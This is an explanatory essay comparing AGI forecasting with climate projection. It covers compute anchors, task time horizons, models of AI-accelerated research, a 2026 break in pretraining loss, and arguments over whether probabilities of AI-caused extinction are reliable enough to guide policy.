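| | Global warming | Arrival of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Thermometers since 1850, ice cores for 800,000 years | Decades of AI research, no arrivals |
| Theory | Conservation of energy and the physics of radiation | Trends in performance, no accepted theory of what AGI requires |
| Target | Average temperature, in degrees | Varies with the definition |
| Models | Dozens, some closely related | Few, mostly by single teams |
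| Resolved forecasts | 17 long-term projections in one study, and new yearly forecasts | None for AGI itself |

The records differ partly because the measuring instruments differ. A degree meant the same in 1900 as it does now, and several groups calculate the global average temperature separately. AI researchers have to keep replacing their tests. Sarma and colleagues cite a set of expert-level questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered about 43% correctly in 2020 and GPT-4 86% in 2023, after which the best models scored too close together for the test to distinguish them. A long record of AI progress therefore has to combine results from many tests, each useful for only a short period.

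Climate scientists also check one another's work far more than AGI forecasters do. The IPCC's 2021 report drew on more than 14,000 peer-reviewed studies, according to Carbon Brief's *The IPCC’s sixth assessment report on climate science* (2021). Hassler's *Systematic Benchmarking of Climate Models* (2026) reviews the standard software researchers use to test models against observations. Sarma and colleagues found no equivalent for AGI. One person or team usually produces each influential forecasting model, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors.

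Climate forecasts can also be checked against outcomes more often than AI forecasts can. In December 2025, Hausfather (2025) published *Zeke's 2026 and 2027 global temperature forecasts* and compared his forecasts with those of other groups. Each one can be scored within weeks of the end of the year it covers. This scoring gives forecasters regular practice in finding their own errors, though getting next year's temperature right doesn't prove that a forecast for 2100 is right.

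Forecasts about AI can also affect what they describe. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals became a target for the industry, and Sarma and colleagues quote him calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A confident forecast of AGI may similarly attract money that brings it closer, or alarm a government into delaying it. Climate forecasts can change how much CO2 people emit but not how the atmosphere responds to it, which is another reason why climate scientists prefer to make their projections conditional on emissions.

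Sarma and colleagues judge that AGI forecasting "more closely resembles early-stage climate projection" than a mature field such as weather forecasting. They mean that the stakes are high, the underlying processes are poorly understood and the events are too rare to provide regular feedback. The comparison fits in two respects, since climate scientists in 1970 also had only a few simple models and no projection that had been checked against decades of later warming.

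The climate projections of the 1970s turned out well because the physics behind them was already sound. Scientists had measured how CO2 absorbs heat, and they could rely on conservation of energy. More models and data later narrowed the uncertainty, but the first projections succeeded without them. AGI forecasters could build dozens of competing models and still lack an established account of what they are modeling.

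The contrast with AI therefore holds for theory and measurement. Climate scientists can calculate the response to an unprecedented cause because they have a tested explanation of how the cause works, and they can check the answer in degrees. But they also go beyond past cases and use expert judgment, so critics are wrong if they say that serious forecasts never do either. Much of the advantage also disappears when the question includes human choices. For example, the IPCC considers it very likely that warming will pass 2°C between 2041 and 2060 in its highest emissions scenario, but unlikely that it will pass 2°C at all this century in the second lowest.

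Predicting when AGI will arrive is like predicting when warming will reach 2°C, in that both require forecasting what people will do. Predicting AGI is harder, because even someone who knew every future investment in AI would not know when AGI would follow. To work that out, forecasters would need something like the 0.45°C figure, a measured relationship between effort and progress that continues to hold as AI advances beyond what anyone has observed.

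## Can trends and models of AI progress stand in for a historical record?

There is no historical record of AGI, but there are records of the inputs to AI research and the partial abilities of existing models. Researchers know roughly how much computing power went into the major models, what it cost, and which tasks the models could complete. Forecasters use these records to estimate dates for AGI in three main ways. One compares the computing power that companies can afford with an estimate of what AGI would require. Another extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI can complete. A third adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. In all three, the forecaster has to decide which point on a measured trend counts as AGI, because the measurements don't determine it.

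### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report on when transformative AI would become affordable. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI with 2020 algorithms and projected how much a company could buy in each later year. Her forecast was the first year in which a company could buy enough.

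Cotra started from the human brain. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had concluded that a computer doing 10¹⁵ operations a second could probably match it, though he thought anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ was plausible. People reach their early thirties after about a billion seconds, so a brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations in growing up, which was Cotra's lowest anchor. Her highest, about 10⁴¹, counted the operations performed by animal nervous systems over the whole of evolution. She gave 65% of her weight to three anchors in between, all based on a neural network about as powerful as a brain. They differed in how long the network would have to work at a task before it could tell whether it was succeeding. She gave 5% to the lifetime anchor, 10% to evolution, 10% to an anchor based on the size of the human genome, and 10% to the chance that all six were too low.

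To estimate when training a transformative model would become affordable, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of US output. The median estimate was about 2050.

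Chip prices and the sizes of past training runs are recorded, but the model's other inputs are judgments. Nobody can count a brain's operations, because a brain doesn't compute in steps as a chip does, and Carlsmith's range alone spans a factor of 10,000. The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and Cotra chose the weights used to combine them into a median. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and evolution use computation so differently from AI training that the comparison is uninformative. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used similar reasoning in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Karnofsky replied that the framework was more useful for setting rough bounds than for making a best guess.

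Later data gave reasons to move the forecast both later and earlier. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the lifetime figure. GPT-4 wasn't AGI, so the lowest anchor in its simplest form was too low. But algorithms improved much faster than Cotra had assumed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. Halving every two and a half years would cut the requirement by a factor of 16 over a decade, while a threefold fall every year would cut it by a factor of 59,000. Epoch AI warns that changing some statistical assumptions could move certain estimates by close to a factor of ten. The estimates also cover capabilities that AI has already reached, which may not be a good guide to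 the ones it hasn't.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she now thought an AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative. By early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that models of this kind gave central estimates in the 2030s. In November 2026, Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the recent acceleration compounds. The forecasts moved this far although no one had learned much more about how many operations a brain performs, which suggests that the brain estimate was not the main source of information in the original forecast.

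### The length of tasks

Time horizons measure AI progress without comparing AI to the brain. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the average time taken by those who succeed. METR then runs an AI on each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve that gives its chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the AI is predicted to succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty rather than the AI's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's on such tasks.

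Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's horizons for recent models: about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.9 for GPT-5.2 and 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. When METR added that result in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so those tasks can no longer reliably measure the trend.

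The uncertainty is also wide below 16 hours. *The Autonomous Frontier* gives a 95% interval for Opus 4.5's horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026), in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, attributes much of the uncertainty to the tasks. There are only about 230 of them, none longer than 30 hours, and the mix of topics at a given length affects the result, often by a factor of two in either direction. Small samples can also distort the curve. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the fitted curve. The paper objects that people were drawing conclusions about AGI from just 14 tasks.

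Extrapolating the trend takes one line of arithmetic:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon).

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month and 2,000 hours a year. A time horizon of 16 hours would have to double 3.4 times to reach 167 hours and 7 times to reach 2,000. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. It also suspected a faster rate since 2024, which later results confirmed, though *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported this at first. The exact rate depends on the tasks as well as on the AIs. When METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

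*AI 2027* also gives weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table compares this curve with steady doubling, starting from 16 hours.

| Target | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 24 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 49 months | 28 months | 21 months |
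| Tasks of any length | Never | Never | 40 months |

The accelerating curve reaches infinity after 40 months because the doubling times of 4, 3.6, 3.24 and so on add up to 4 ÷ 0.1. The starting point barely matters. An AI with a horizon of one second would also reach infinity in 40 months if its first doubling took four months. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal argued that the curve fitted the past data badly and that the forecasters had given little reason for choosing it.

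The forecasters gave two reasons to expect an accelerating curve. An AI that could do anything a person can, however long it took, would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. They also thought that moving from one-year tasks to two-year tasks requires fewer new skills than moving from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of titotal's corrections and revised the model, but continued to defend an accelerating curve as plausible. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that people strongly disagree about the curve's shape and that the choice of shape can lead to vastly different predictions.

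Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, he found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in horizons may have been easy for this reason. The steady climb above 30 minutes also provides no evidence that longer tasks become easier to add, which the accelerating curve requires, but the tasks tested only reach about 30 hours, well short of those in dispute.

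Even the current horizon is now a matter of opinion. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra guessed that the horizon on software tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, and she expected METR to struggle to write tasks that could measure it. If the horizon started at 100 hours and doubled every four months, it would reach a work-month in 3 months instead of 14.

The choice of target is more of a problem, because the data don't show what level counts as AGI. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster cut the horizon required to automate coding from three years to one. At the update's doubling times of 4 to 4.5 months, that judgment alone brings the date forward by six or seven months. METR says an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do any 8-hour job, because its human testers, like new hires, know little about a project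 beforehand and work on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

### Benchmarks and real work

Ramez Naam thinks the extrapolations fail for this reason. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated time horizons with OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs on the companies' internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The *AI 2027* scenario's figure was more than 110 times as long as the horizon at either company.

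A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every four months, they would trail the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that horizons on real work grow more slowly. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much less from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, so the lag would keep increasing. However, four months is a short period, and the comparison uses horizons inferred from other benchmarks.

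Other evidence supports his general point. When maintainers of software projects reviewed AI agents' code that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests, they would have rejected roughly half of it, according to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's evaluations (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One task was to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

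METR responds to such criticism that time horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, though some are much longer than others. If so, forecasters who account for AI's weakness at messy work would predict a later date, but they could still extrapolate from the trend. However, there is no obvious number of hours that it takes to judge which of two philosophical arguments is better, and AI companies find it harder to train models on tasks where nobody can check the answer quickly. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs that kind of judgment can accept all of METR's data and still expect AGI much later.

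### When AI speeds up AI research

The extrapolations discussed so far take the pace of progress as given. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, also models the pace itself, because AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI would be 24 months away without AI's help. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast and the speed stays there, AGI is about 14 months away. If the speedup starts at 1.7 and doubles every year, AGI is about 10 months away.

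The group's model tracks effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. In the model, an Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a certain level. This is an AI so good that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Automated coding then speeds up research, so effective compute grows faster, leading to AI that can automate the rest of research. The group first used time horizons to set the level required for the Automated Coder, but Lifland and colleagues now prefer to use uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

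They explain the reasoning with a simple version that has three inputs. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that doubles is the uplift minus one. It has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

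There are some data for the first two inputs, but they conflict. A METR experiment found uplifts of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4. They had reported 1.25 in an earlier survey, which would mean that uplift minus one grew twelvefold in seven months, doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the doubling time to about three and a half months, because the newest model was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthens it further, to five months, partly in deference to colleagues. The table shows the results of using these different figures in the same formula.

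| Uplift in August 2026 | Months to an uplift of 20, doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (low end of METR's experiment) | 44 | 32 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 21 | 15 |
| 4 (survey of Anthropic's employees) | 13 | 10 |

With the third input held fixed, the forecast therefore ranges from under a year to almost four years. The target of 20 is also a judgment. The forecasters lowered it from the full model's median of 32 because AI can complete coding tasks even if it does them less efficiently than people. The choice of target matters less here than it does with time horizons, since moving from 20 to 32 adds only three and a half months.

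Surveys and counts of code are both poor measures of uplift. In a July note on an "expenditure horizon", METR (2026) lists self-reported estimates of uplift, mostly between 2 and 4, and advises caution with them. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code, but more code doesn't translate easily into more progress.

Overall progress is a better target, though outsiders can hardly measure it. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues stress that the 1.7-fold speedup they derived from this estimate is a much bigger change than making every employee 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so faster employees spend more of their time waiting for results. Their forecast revision depended more on METR's estimate than on anything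 else, but readers can't check that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In August the forecasters had been somewhat reassured by a different check. They set the requirement for the Automated Coder in three ways, using time horizons, uplift and the revenue of AI companies, and got similar dates. But each method supplies only one input to the same model, so a mistake elsewhere in the model would affect all three dates. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, built a simpler, related model with eight parameters. In February 2026, according to METR, its forecast for 99% automation of AI research was about 2032, later than the forecasters' own dates for full automation tended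 to be by that autumn. The difference shows that people with the same data can still reach dates years apart when they model the feedback loop themselves, though it doesn't show that either forecast is wrong.

Like climate projections, the group's August dates were conditional. They assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

### The trend that broke in 2026

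Extrapolation assumes that a trend will continue or bend in a predictable way. In November 2026, OpenAI released data on a trend that did neither. The data measure loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss is the average logarithmic score of the model's predictions, and lower is better. The same rule can score human forecasters. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that this measure is key to understanding progress in AI. He published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its code.

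Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lowered loss as much as five years at the old rate would have.

Theory didn't predict the sevenfold acceleration either. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that relate loss to computing power. Typically each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fixed share of the avoidable loss. If the share is 20%, avoidable loss of 1.00 falls to 0.80, then 0.64, then 0.51, so with steady growth in computing power, loss should fall more and more slowly. A sevenfold acceleration means that computing power grew much faster than before, the algorithms or data improved, or the measurement is flawed.

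A measurement error is possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small. OpenAI's change to how its models divide text into pieces can also affect the scores, but it wouldn't explain a break in 2026 because it came with GPT-4o in 2024.

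AI may have accelerated the research, as the AI Futures Project's model would suggest. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of the data, in which loss differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If the company was catching up, the slow line understates the underlying rate of progress and the steep line overstates it. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-3.5, loss fell by 0.04 to 0.05 a year, only about twice the earlier rate.

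It is also unclear how well loss measures ability. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general capability index as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also points out that loss leaves out such gains, but he considers it an excellent tool for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's.

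In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that loss broke from its trend while two capability indexes did not. Three METR researchers hypothesized in December that the gap could be due to differences in how well models use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

An earlier break in the trend also appeared on some measures but not others. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures at around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It found no acceleration on the fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

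If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should fall more slowly again once it has used the accumulated research. If AI is driving the acceleration, the decline should stay steep or get steeper as the models improve. The next few models will help distinguish these explanations, but a forecaster working in December 2026 has to choose a slope before seeing them.

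## Are probabilities for unprecedented AI events only guesses written as numbers?

Even a forecast built on measured trends depends on someone's judgment about which point on the trend counts as AGI. Estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone depend much more on judgment. They reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic that followed online. Published estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks extinction is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says 10 to 20% but told CNN that anyone who gives such a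 number is "really just making a wild guess".

Narayanan and Kapoor had developed that complaint into an argument two years earlier, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments using extinction forecasts to justify costly policies, such as restricting AI development, but not to the forecasts as academic work or to companies using them privately.

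### Past cases, theory or judgment

Their argument runs as follows:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic with past cases, with a theory, or with a record of good judgment.
2. Extinction caused by AI resembles no past event closely enough to supply a base rate.
3. No reliable theory describes how AI will develop or how people will govern it.
4. Nobody can build a relevant record of judgment on an event so rare, so distant and so unlike anything else.
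5. Governments therefore shouldn't rest costly policies on these probabilities.

The second step is the reference class problem again. The third step needs more explanation, because a good theory can replace past cases altogether. Suppose a Texas hold'em player needs one more heart with one card to come. The player can see six cards, four of them hearts, so nine of the 46 unseen cards are hearts. The chance of getting a heart is therefore 19.6%, even if nobody has ever played this exact hand.

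Narayanan and Kapoor think asteroids are the one threat to human survival whose probability can be calculated. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls as energy rises. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a one-megaton impact happens once a century and that each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts five times rarer. A million megatons is six tenfold increases, so an impact that large would happen about once in 1.6 million years (100 × 5⁶). Scientists can use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and destroy world agriculture.

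Some forecasters are now collecting estimates for smaller AI disasters as well as the largest ones. Tetlock is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems estimate the chance of harms ranging from the loss of a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. The systems put the chance that AI causes the death of 10% of the population at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones.

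Forecasters may well get a record of moderate AI disasters to extrapolate from. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. But extrapolating from small asteroids to large ones works because the same physics governs both. The experts mostly expected moderate AI disasters to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Faulty software that blacks out a city has little in common with an AI that sets out to eliminate people, so a long record of blackouts might be almost no help in estimating the risk of extinction.

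Philosophers have also tried to derive a probability by dividing the question into parts. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen 2026) describes four ways in which humanity might survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. Powerful AI could have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable any AI that has such goals. Extinction requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of extinction is about 6%. At 80% each it is 41%, and at 90% it is 66%. This improves on a bare number because anyone can follow the multiplication and dispute an input. But the inputs are still judgments, and moderate disagreements about each of them lead to very different estimates.

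### Four months of persuasion

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave its experts and superforecasters a good opportunity to narrow their differences. It ran from June to October, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Participants discussed their reasons and could earn money by persuading others. The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

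| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The median expert's estimate was about eight times the median superforecaster's, and few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written reasons and found ordinary speculation instead of quantitative models. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet, because computers run faster in the cold. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone.

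The Forecasting Research Institute then recruited 22 people who disagreed about the danger and asked them to find out why. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

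This supports the suspicion that the numbers mostly reflect the outlook people arrived with, but it doesn't show that the participants knew nothing. The skeptics gave a 30% chance of severe negative effects from AI over the next thousand years and the concerned group gave 40%, so part of their disagreement was about timing and severity.

Averaging many forecasts can't remove an error that most of the forecasters share, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they share one. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and many forecasters belong to communities that worry about extinction. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, cites a 2024 survey in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. He points out that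 most of them were academics with no company affiliation. This is decent evidence that the worry isn't a sales tactic, but academics may also have chosen the field because they believed in its power.

Because nobody could score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay anyone, the tournament's organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. In tests on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that participants in future tournaments will start from this one's published medians and adjust them slightly. If so, the estimates would move closer together without anyone having learned more about AI.

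### How many forecasts expose a bad forecaster?

Suppose a forecaster who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% has a better record on everyday questions than one who puts it at one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the better record is no reason to trust the 1% estimate, because a forecaster can greatly overestimate rare dangers with little effect on their average score.

They support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

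The trillion is roughly the number of scores needed to distinguish F's small lead over G from luck. F and G differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%. If that probability is p, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (0.01 − p)², which averages 0.01²/3 over those events. Averaged over all events, the difference is 100 times smaller, about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. Luck gives a single score a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). F's lead becomes visible when this standard deviation is no bigger than the lead, which requires N = 0.1/(3.3 × 10⁻⁷)², or about 10¹². Under the logarithmic score, the lead is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the same formula gives about 10⁸.

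The arithmetic is right, but an evaluator could design a much better test. If F and G forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either score, on the same assumptions. An evaluator could also ignore the average and look only at the events to which a forecaster gave 1%. If none of 299 such independent events happened, that would count against the forecaster at the usual 5% level, because the chance of that result if the forecasts were right is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 0.05.

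This check quickly detects the error of someone who gives 1% to one-in-a-million events. G's error is harder to detect, because the events G puts at 1% happen about 0.5% of the time. Among 2,000 such events, about 20 should occur if G is right, but only about 10 will, and the check then detects G's overestimate about 80% of the time. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call a systematic overestimate of rare risks "empirically undetectable". The check does become harder as the stated probability falls. If a forecaster gives each event a 0.01% chance, about 30,000 events must all fail to occur before the evidence counts against the forecaster.

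None of this shows that forecasting skill transfers to AI. A forecaster could pass the check on wars, elections and storms and still be badly wrong about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a brilliant election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. A good record on elections would not persuade anyone to believe this. Testing forecasters only on questions about AI would help, but hundreds of independent questions would be hard to find because one unexpected advance can settle dozens at once.

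A short track record can also favour forecasters who underestimate rare risks. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, considers a world with a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic or another large catastrophe. Someone who correctly says 2% every year will look worse than someone who says 0.1% until a catastrophe happens. Under the logarithmic score, after 49 years without a catastrophe, the accurate forecaster has a total penalty of 0.99 points and the other has only 0.05. A catastrophe in the fiftieth year adds 3.9 and 6.9 points respectively, which puts the accurate forecaster ahead, but if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to update the scores.

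Narayanan and Kapoor think this heavy penalty pushes uncertain forecasters towards high numbers. Suppose someone considers 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million equally plausible. Their expected score is best if they report the average, 0.34%, although their middle value is 0.01%. But 0.34% is the chance of the event for a person who finds the three equally plausible, so reporting it isn't a distortion. It does depend more on the highest probability they take seriously than on the middle one.

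### Evidence and legitimacy

Even if a forecaster passed every check, Narayanan and Kapoor would object to a policy based on that person's unexplained number, because they hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans open releases of AI models, unlike someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby, owes an explanation to the people and companies that would have benefited from the releases.

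This is a political claim, and better evidence alone can't refute it. It also depends on which option counts as the default. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because restrictions limit what people may do. But people who fear AI could reply that they never agreed to the risk. The old question of whether a government needs special justification only when it acts, or also when it permits something dangerous, has little to do with forecasting.

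The size of the probability matters most when officials multiply it by the harm. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. Some people also count everyone who might otherwise have been born, which makes even a tiny probability outweigh all other concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

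*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) gives a more modest calculation of the same type. If mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save over eight million lives on average. This calculation requires knowing how much the work reduces the risk, not the total risk, but the reduction is no easier to measure. Gowers was explaining why mathematicians might choose to work on AI safety, a private decision of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor do not challenge. A minister who used the same calculation to justify banning a technology would have to defend the 0.1% in public.

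### Replies from forecasters

Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends the use of probabilities for unique events. If engineers say that landing people on Mars by 2050 is "unlikely", a space agency doesn't know whether they mean 5% or 25%, and it might plan differently for each. Like Halpern, Alexander notes that the same 50% can reflect very different amounts of knowledge, but he sees no problem in this because people can ask how much evidence supports the number.

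Alexander's best argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. If they give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader who uses 17% will do better over many such questions than one who uses 38% instead. He concludes that the number deserves to be called the chance of the event, whatever philosophers think probability is.

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities, but they object that the extinction estimates are unreliable. The oil trader example is less helpful against this objection. The trader can find out over the years that 17% was a better number than 38%, but nobody can test an extinction estimate of 20% against one of 2% in the same way. Alexander's own estimate in that essay was a 20% chance of extinction by 2100, and Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that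 Alexander has elsewhere put the risk at between one in five and one in three.

Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than other probabilities. He says that someone with no knowledge should say 50%, and that people who find this absurd must know something, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. The second point is persuasive, but the 50% depends on how one lists the outcomes. Extinction gets a half if the list is "extinction" and "no extinction", but a third if it is "extinction", "a lesser catastrophe" and "neither". By November 2026 he was less confident that forecasting skill carries over to AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field in which techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail.

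Molly Hickman, then a product manager at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor. She noted that they call the risk "negligible" themselves, and that people interpret such words very differently. She also argued that changes in a forecast carry information. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, newspapers disagreed about whether it would, while the probability on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11. That question resolved within months, however, so forecasters had far more evidence than they do on extinction.

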